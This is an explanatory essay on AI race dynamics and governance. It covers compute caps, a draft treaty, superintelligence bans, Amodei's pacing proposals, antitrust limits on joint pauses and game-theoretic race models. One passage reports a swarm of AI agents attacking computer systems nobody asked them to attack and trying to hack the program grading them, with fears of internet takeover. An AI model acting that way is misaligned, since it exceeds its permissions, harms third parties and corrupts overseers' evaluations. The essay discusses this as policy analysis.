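The company could also try to avoid the remote governor by using a cluster that performs fewer than 10^18 operations per second, which is too small to need permission. At that speed, the cluster would need about 32 years to reach the cap. Moving abroad might work better, if the company found a country outside the treaty and a supply of chips without the security features. To prevent this, Aguirre proposes that the treaty countries restrict exports of advanced hardware.

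Anthropic's framework would place fewer restrictions on the same company. The company could carry out the full run of 3 × 10^27 operations without needing permission, but it would have to certify to the agency every year that it was following its own safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

### A draft treaty to stop the race

The idea of an international cap goes back at least to November 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* offered a draft based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The paper warned that the danger would probably continue until regulation could "halt the race to godlike AI".

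The most detailed version comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their draft prohibits training any model with more than 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. The run in the example would use 3,000 times that limit. Developers had already exceeded it with several well-known models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

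The draft sets the limit so low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and to leave a margin in case algorithms improve. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the limit, and anyone could download many of them. The draft leaves existing models in use but forbids more than 10^23 operations of further training on an old model, so that nobody could make it much more capable.

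Anyone could train a model freely with fewer than 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer could use only techniques on an approved list and would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, either of whom could refuse. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 operations in a week and 10^24 in about two years.

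Any larger group of chips would have to be kept in a facility that its government had declared and that inspectors could visit. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips and move them there. If someone broke the rules, countries would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the project.

A council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could make new policy only if all its members agreed, and any member could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the system day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

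The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. They think a halt would fail without this restriction, because better algorithms would let developers do more and more within the limit. A single invention can bring a sudden gain, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a 7.2-fold saving in computing power by itself. If such research continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them or should want to.

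AI companies could keep selling the models they already had and develop specialised products such as self-driving cars and medical tools, for which the technical body could grant exceptions. But the draft would bar them from building ever more capable general models, perhaps for decades. This would stop most of their progress and rule out the product that the leading firms are trying to make. The draft doesn't set the number of firms, though frontier developers could do little that smaller companies could not. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up the American lead.

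Scher and colleagues describe the race as a collective action problem, and mention Elon Musk's suggestion that he joined it because others would build superintelligence without him. They use this to explain why every relevant company and government has to stop together, though a critic could read it as an excuse for racing. They want governments to adopt their plan, which would end the competition to build more powerful AI. Read strictly, the charge is that nobody in the field treats competition as changeable, and this draft is enough to refute it.

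It is much less certain that such a treaty would work. Scher and colleagues point to earlier agreements that made powerful countries give up weapons they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and under a 1991 treaty Washington and Moscow each had to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. But Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty against their spread. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show an agreement is possible but don't show that it will be effective. They also hold their own treaty to a higher standard because they believe a single violation could kill everyone.

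They admit that the political will for the full agreement doesn't exist, and suggest that governments start with confidence-building measures and work up to it. The restrictions would last until the dangers had passed. Possible conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, strong protection against misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

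### Prohibiting superintelligence

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft partly to show what the Future of Life Institute's much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence* would mean in practice. The statement, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people signed it early on, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In the organisers' polling, 64 percent of people agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo, according to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a forum post from the time.

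The statement would restrict only what companies build, so they could stay as numerous and move as fast as they liked as long as they were not building superintelligence. It also makes public support a condition, which a purely technical safety test would not.

The statement is short, which helped so many different people to sign it, but it leaves open who would judge whether scientists agree, how anyone would measure public support, and how an inspector would recognise a forbidden project. The last gap matters most for enforcement, because nobody can test whether a system outperforms all humans until it exists. A law would need some earlier sign of danger, which is why the detailed plans fall back on computing power.

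In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in September, Miotti (2026), who founded the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to legislate now rather than wait for "another warning shot". Part of ControlAI's case is that companies can't be left to police themselves. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written with Miotti, cited a newspaper report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models were too dangerous. The company had just said it could no longer rule out that one of its AIs had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest risk rating in its own safety rules.

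In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026), Miotti argues for a treaty on the grounds that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If that is right, superintelligence does not fit the usual account of a race to the bottom, in which each competitor gains by going ahead whatever the others do. A country that built something it could not control would gain nothing, even if it came first. Grace makes a similar point with the example of eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because almost everyone can see that it would do them no good.

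The comparison works only for governments that share Miotti's view of the danger. A government that believes its own scientists could control a superintelligence still has a reason to build one first, and may suspect its rivals of thinking the same way. That is why Scher and colleagues devote so much of their draft to inspection. So persuading governments of the danger could do as much to end the race as any rule, because it would remove their reason to race rather than only forbid them to.

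Some advocates want individual countries to act before every government agrees. A guest commentary that the British defence think tank RUSI published in June 2026 recommends that the United Kingdom ban superintelligence domestically and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would punish violators with up to 20 years in prison and pause work on advanced AI until regulations are in place, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026).

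Later that month President Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. If Congress passed the ban without such a scheme, American companies would have to stop while their Chinese rivals carried on. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

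## Joint projects and agreements to slow down together

A company or country that stops alone loses its place to those that continue. Some people in AI safety have therefore proposed that rivals merge their efforts or all slow down at the same time.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would negotiate the terms case by case, and the typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

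The rival would then build AGI with OpenAI's help and would presumably own it, since the promise includes no transfer of shares or control. OpenAI's stated mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity. According to the passage in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, OpenAI would consider that mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve it.

A company that kept this promise would stop competing just as AGI came within reach. But OpenAI never defined a "value-aligned" project or said how anyone would measure closeness to AGI, and Felstead objects that it set no goalposts. OpenAI would judge its rival's values and chances itself, and it would have a strong financial reason to rate them low. The promise may also have lapsed, because it covers only projects that come close to AGI before OpenAI does. If Brockman is right that OpenAI got there in September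 2026, no rival can meet that condition any more.

### One consortium instead of many companies

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed replacing all competing developers of advanced AI with a single institution. Under their plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a group of countries would jointly support this highly secure institution, forbid everyone else to develop advanced AI, and share the benefits equitably among themselves. Companies could still make narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks.

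This would change market structure more than any of the licences or caps. A single developer that answers to governments would replace several frontier developers that answer mainly to investors. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to this, and they didn't work out the laws that would enforce it. Countries outside the consortium would have no right to a share of the benefits and no duty to obey the ban, so a powerful country that stayed out would have good reason to build its own AGI.

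By 2026 Miotti was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. The joint plans that drew the most attention by then were much less drastic than the consortium. They would keep the companies separate and slow them all down.

### What company employees asked for in July 2026

AI had begun to speed up AI research. If an AI could design its own successor without human help, and the successor could do the same, progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.

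In a June 2026 essay, which Felstead (2026) discusses in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded companies, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions and agree in advance on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide disputes. Anthropic argued that if one company paused alone, this would merely change which company was in the lead.

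The employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28. It eventually received 1,324 signatures, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the government's help in developing tools to slow AI development, but it doesn't ask any company to slow down yet, and it proposes no speed, date or trigger. Fortune (2026) described it as a request for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary".

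Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved. The modest wording probably helped people with such different views, and their employers' executives, sign the same text.

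Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) dropped the "if" and argued that companies had to start improving their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build the next generation. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to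 take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

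Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Critics doubt that such evaluators would be independent, but some kind of inspection has to come before the limits, because a promise to slow down does little good if rivals can't tell whether a company is keeping it. Committing to evaluators is also the only step that Anthropic could take alone, and it doesn't slow anybody down. The second step would slow companies down, but Amodei acknowledged that parts of it were legally difficult and would need the government's support.

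Under his plan, companies would take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that they had done so. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, backed Amodei the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk replied only "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Three competitors were saying publicly that they would like the race to be slower, which is what one would expect if they were caught in a collective action problem. But Musk had committed to nothing, and Altman had committed OpenAI only to admitting evaluators, which doesn't slow anyone down.

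President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China. Two days after the essay appeared, he called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. This was a serious setback for the plan because its second step depended on Washington.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and he used the occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact,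 back data centre expansion*, 2026).

None of these commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Audits might delay an occasional release, but a company could pass them all while doubling the speed of its research. The accord includes something like Amodei's first step but not the other two, so the auditors will have no agreed pace to check.

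The White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Regulation would make it harder for a company to drop its audits, but it wouldn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

### The first numbers for a speed limit

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave figures for pacing and outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Amodei still considered it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

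The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company that has trained a model that advances the frontier may not use it to help improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would start with a voluntary 14 days as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that this could grow over time. Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

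The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Anthropic's models would bring AI to a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which would just reach the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. The true delay would be shorter in either case, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

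The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think even a year or two of slowdown is too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need a deal with China. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

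### Why US law may forbid a joint pause

Companies that wanted to agree on a pause would have to comply with the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against monopolies and cartels. Section 1 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. They automatically condemn a few kinds, which lawyers call illegal per se. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. If five car makers agree to build fewer cars, prices go up, and a court will not consider whether they had a good reason.

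Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that a joint pause has the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. The risk depends on how the companies set it up, and he goes through several versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. The company stops work on the model and tells its rivals, who stop work on similar ones. They all resume work once researchers have dealt with the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

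Rivals that each decide for themselves whether to stop face little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. If they sign a contract to stop, a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output. In a middle option, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.

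The companies would trust a pause more if it came with firm commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties for cheating. But each of these would also help prove in court that the companies had made an illegal agreement, so the legally safest arrangement gives each company the least reason to believe that the others will stop.

OpenAI's Charter has a similar problem. OpenAI can lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But it also promised to assist its rival, and the two would presumably have to agree on the terms of that help. Felstead thinks a court might see this as an agreement to restrict output.

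The companies could argue that their pause made people safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers in 1978. The engineers' professional association had forbidden members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient with AI companies, since the dangers are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so a pause that cost customers $1 billion could cost the companies $3 billion.

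### A duty to compete that Congress can change

Competition between AI companies is thus partly a legal requirement. American law lets any company slow down alone but restricts companies' freedom to slow down together. Someone who says that the companies "can't" agree to stop may be describing a statute, which legislators can amend.

Congress has already made exceptions to antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason and by limiting damages to the actual loss. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The research act does not protect agreements to restrict output, but Felstead suggests that Congress could amend it to allow pauses that have a specific safety trigger, a time limit and a public review process.

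An order from Congress would be an even cleaner solution. If a law required every frontier developer to stop work when a model crossed a defined danger threshold, companies that stopped would be obeying the law and could hardly be guilty of conspiracy. Felstead considers this the least likely solution in the near term. The licences and caps that others in the field have proposed would work the same way, because a government would impose them.

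Regulators could also help without new legislation. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones on February 23, 2026, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. They could use the new guidelines to explain when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before they carry it out.

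Officials have not been quick to encourage less rivalry. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, said that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and that it was also a blessing that they constantly overtake one another (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). Baasch was praising the race as good policy, which supports the critics' view that people created it but also means that people in power want to keep it.

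Antitrust law is at most part of the reason AI companies keep racing. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no company paused, which Felstead attributes to their lack of confidence that the others would follow. Companies have also cooperated when their own products were at stake. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. This suggests that they will accept some legal uncertainty when they want something enough. It doesn't prove that their fear of antitrust law is an excuse, because sharing information about copying carries much less legal risk than agreeing to stop work.

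### Is the request for an exemption a ruse?

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This request went much further than new guidelines. The administration called it "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to protect their businesses from competitors.

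Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already questioned the companies' sincerity in September, because they wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption from existing law (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Ferguson does not oppose cooperation between competitors in itself, and in 2024 he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

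Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They would still let companies hold structured talks about safety, but without immunity from antitrust law, as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". In their view, governing the pace is ultimately the government's job.

There is a good economic reason for the suspicion. In an invented example, five companies each spend $10 billion a year on a new model because the others do. If they all agree to train one every two years instead, each saves $5 billion a year and loses no customers to the other four. They would save this money whether or not the agreement made anybody safer. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also gives a financial explanation, remarking that a race to build the biggest models,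 at a cost of billions, may not be the best sales pitch.

A company could sign an agreement to slow down because it feared a catastrophe or because it wanted to cut its costs, so support for pacing reveals little about motives. Support for a binding law reveals more, because a law would stay in force even if companies stopped liking it, and they would need no exemption to obey it. Amodei asks for such a law in his November essay. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. Someone who only wanted a cartel would have little reason to ask for either provision. This counts against the theory that pacing is a ruse in Anthropic's case, but not in the case of the other companies that sought the exemption.

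Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, isn't persuaded by Anthropic's support for regulation. He believes Amodei is sincere but notes that the company has consistently asked for rules that would give it an advantage, such as requiring rivals to run tests it already runs. He prefers tougher enforcement of existing laws, and cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

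Felstead and the opponents of an exemption agree more than they first appear to. Felstead also rejects a general exemption and calls suspicion of agreements between competitors "well-founded". He wants a narrow exception, with conditions that would stop companies from using safety as cover for ordinary collusion. The companies reportedly requested a much broader exemption.

### Who would keep the lead

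Pacing would slow the industry but leave most of its structure unchanged. Companies would keep the same owners and go on competing to build the most capable AI. Amodei presents this as an advantage, writing that developers could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Karpf points out that when Amodei proposed to slow the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors don't seem to have expected pacing to hurt the company. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of the waiting period.

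Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on how legislators write the rule. If one company is six months ahead of another and both have to wait 60 days after every new model, they lose the same amount of time and the leader stays six months ahead.

Under a fixed ceiling, like Aguirre's cap on computing power, the leader would have to stop when it reached the limit. The follower would catch up six months later, so the leader would lose its head start in building larger models.

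Anthropic's voluntary commitment requires a 14-day wait only for a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If a law with a 60-day wait used the same test, the leader would have to wait, but a follower with less capable models would not. The follower could gain up to 60 days with each generation of models, which could erase a six-month lead after three generations.

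## What models of an AI race take as fixed

A cap or a waiting period changes how much a company gains by racing. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how large that change has to be before companies slow down. Researchers have built game-theoretic models of AI races since at least 2013. A critic might expect these models to contain the disputed assumption that competition is natural, since a model of a race has to begin with competitors.

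### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two companies each decide whether to pace their work or race. The invented numbers in the table stand for how good each outcome is for the company making the choice, counting both profit and safety. The rival faces the same numbers.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 5 | 1 |

The two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival paces, a company gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. If its rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and get 1 each, although they could have had 4 each by pacing.

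A company that is certain its rival will pace still gets more by racing, so trust doesn't solve the problem, but a large enough penalty does. If a government fines racers 1.5, racing gives 3.5 against a rival that paces and −0.5 against one that races, while pacing still gives 4 and 0. Without the fine, racing is worth exactly 1 more than pacing whatever the rival does, so any penalty above 1 makes pacing the better choice.

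Without the fine, racing alone could still be worth less, say 3 instead of 5, because a rushed system might cause a disaster that also hurts the company that built it. The company would still prefer to race if its rival races (1 rather than 0), but it would prefer to pace if its rival paces (4 rather than 3). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

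The company's best choice now depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing gives the company 4*p* on average and racing gives 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Pacing is therefore better when *p* is above 50 percent. At 60 percent, pacing gives 2.4 and racing gives 2.2, while at 40 percent, pacing gives 1.6 and racing gives 1.8.

So companies in a stag hunt may need only good evidence about each other, such as inspectors' reports, while companies in a prisoner's dilemma need someone to change the payoffs. Public discussion tends to blur the two games. In July 2026 Axios called the AI companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" on the grounds that any company or country that slowed down alone risked defeat, but a company that slows down alone gets 0 in both games. The games differ in whether a company would still want to race if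 all its rivals had really slowed down. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, which describes a stag hunt if the company meant it.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety, and each changes a value in the example. More trust raises *p*. A larger shared gain from cooperation raises the 4, and better protection for a company that cooperates alone raises the 0. A smaller reward for exploiting other companies' restraint lowers the 5 or the 3. A worse result when nobody cooperates lowers the 1.

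Small changes to the payoffs can matter. If a government promised contracts worth 0.5 to any company in the stag hunt that paced while its rival raced, pacing would be the better choice once *p* passed 33 percent, rather than 50.

Askell and colleagues want companies to work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, reward high standards and correct misconceptions about AI development. These measures would change what companies know and what they gain by cooperating, but not how many companies there are or who owns them.

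### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

The number of rivals is a variable in an older model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

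A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care which of them wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how able any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the team gains *se*/*µ* for each unit of safety it gives up. But the cut also makes the team's own win more dangerous. Each of the *n* teams already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, so this added danger lowers its expected payoff by 1/*n* per unit. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that formula gives more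 than 1.

With *µ* at 1 and enmity at its maximum, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose one fifth, which raises the chance to 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60 percent for five teams and to zero for two.

Armstrong and colleagues, writing four years before Chiang's essay, respond to these results by suggesting ways to change the race. These include encouraging teams to merge, building trust between nations, sharing technology, starting joint projects and steering research towards methods that reward recklessness less. They think that *µ*, which measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking, depends mostly on the technology, but they want people to change the level of hostility and the number of rivals.

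One of their results is a problem for plans that rely on openness. If two maximally hostile teams know each other's abilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer safety precautions. This doesn't show that outside evaluators are a bad idea, since Amodei wants them to check whether companies keep their safety commitments, not to tell rivals how far ahead a company is. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

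The model holds the goal fixed. Each team can choose how careful to be, but it can't drop out, and some team always builds the AI.

### Why firms might race towards a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) starts from market structure. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

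The three also find a critical number of firms below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than that, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains, in an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

In an invented example, two firms could build AGI, and whichever builds it has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each firm loses 100. Without a catastrophe, the winner gains 10 and the loser gains nothing. A firm that stays out while its rival builds AGI has an expected payoff of −20. If it joins the race and has an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is −20 + (0.5 × 0.8 × 10), or −16. Both firms therefore join, although each would get 0 if neither built AGI.

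The size of the catastrophe does not affect this decision, because the firm suffers it whether or not it joins. Joining improves the firm's position by 4 whether the loss from the catastrophe is 100 or 1,000. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect" and concludes that greater danger does not deter racers. In Tan's model, greater danger even widens the range of conditions under which rational players release an AGI at an expected loss. Disasters short of extinction would not stop them either, since the winner would still take everything.

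This reasoning holds only if the rival will build AGI whatever the firm does. If the rival would also hold back, the firm's expected payoff is 8 − 20 = −12 from building AGI alone and 0 from not building it, so the catastrophe again affects its decision. Tan openly assumes that the rival will build, describing a race already under way in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". Of these models, Tan's comes closest to what the critics describe.

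Tan does, however, propose two remedies. One is to share the prize. If the winner in the example had to give half its gain to the other firm, each firm could expect −16 whether it joined or stayed out, so neither would have a reason to join. The other is to make developers liable for the harm they cause. Tan argues that liability would deter a developer who can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, even though nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

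Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fewer firms, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down as well. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may support regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to keep up with its rivals. This gives AI companies a selfish reason, unrelated to forming a cartel, to ask for binding rules.

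Their results on resources complicate the case for limiting compute. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make AGI safer, because they can pursue both safety and speed. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. The finding about resources is a stronger argument against rationing chips than against Aguirre's cap on training. A firm short of chips may run fewer safety tests, while a firm that reaches a training cap can still use its spare chips for testing.

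Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study politics and economics, so their paper is weak evidence about the habits of AI safety researchers. But it shows that someone can model the AI race and still treat the number of competitors as a choice for governments.

### Whether countries are in a prisoner's dilemma

Two mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation that has since applied it to AGI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes a game in which two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*. A country that keeps to the normal programme while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than half, of getting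 AGI first.

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Here *x* is the chance that a country that doesn't accelerate beats one that does, *A* − *B* is how much more coming first is worth than coming second, and *c* is the harm from the added danger of accelerating. Suppose *x* is 30 percent and *A* − *B* is 10. A country that accelerates against a slower rival raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 0.2 × 10, or 2. If *c* is less than 2, both countries accelerate. If *c* is more than 2, they are in a stag hunt, and each holds back as long as it expects the other to.

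In Abraham and colleagues' model, the size of the danger determines which game the countries are playing, whereas in Tan's model it deters no country from racing. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have yet to choose whether to race, while in Tan's model a country's rivals are already racing. So a government's best policy may depend on whether it thinks the race has started.

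Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and when the normal programme yields more in the meantime. A policy that made careful AI products more profitable could therefore encourage cooperation even if it did nothing about AGI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that racing is in a country's own interest. They begin with the payoffs they think advocates of racing have in mind: 3 each if both countries hold back, 2 each if both race, and 4 for a country that races alone while the other gets 0. They then change three of the numbers in this prisoner's dilemma.

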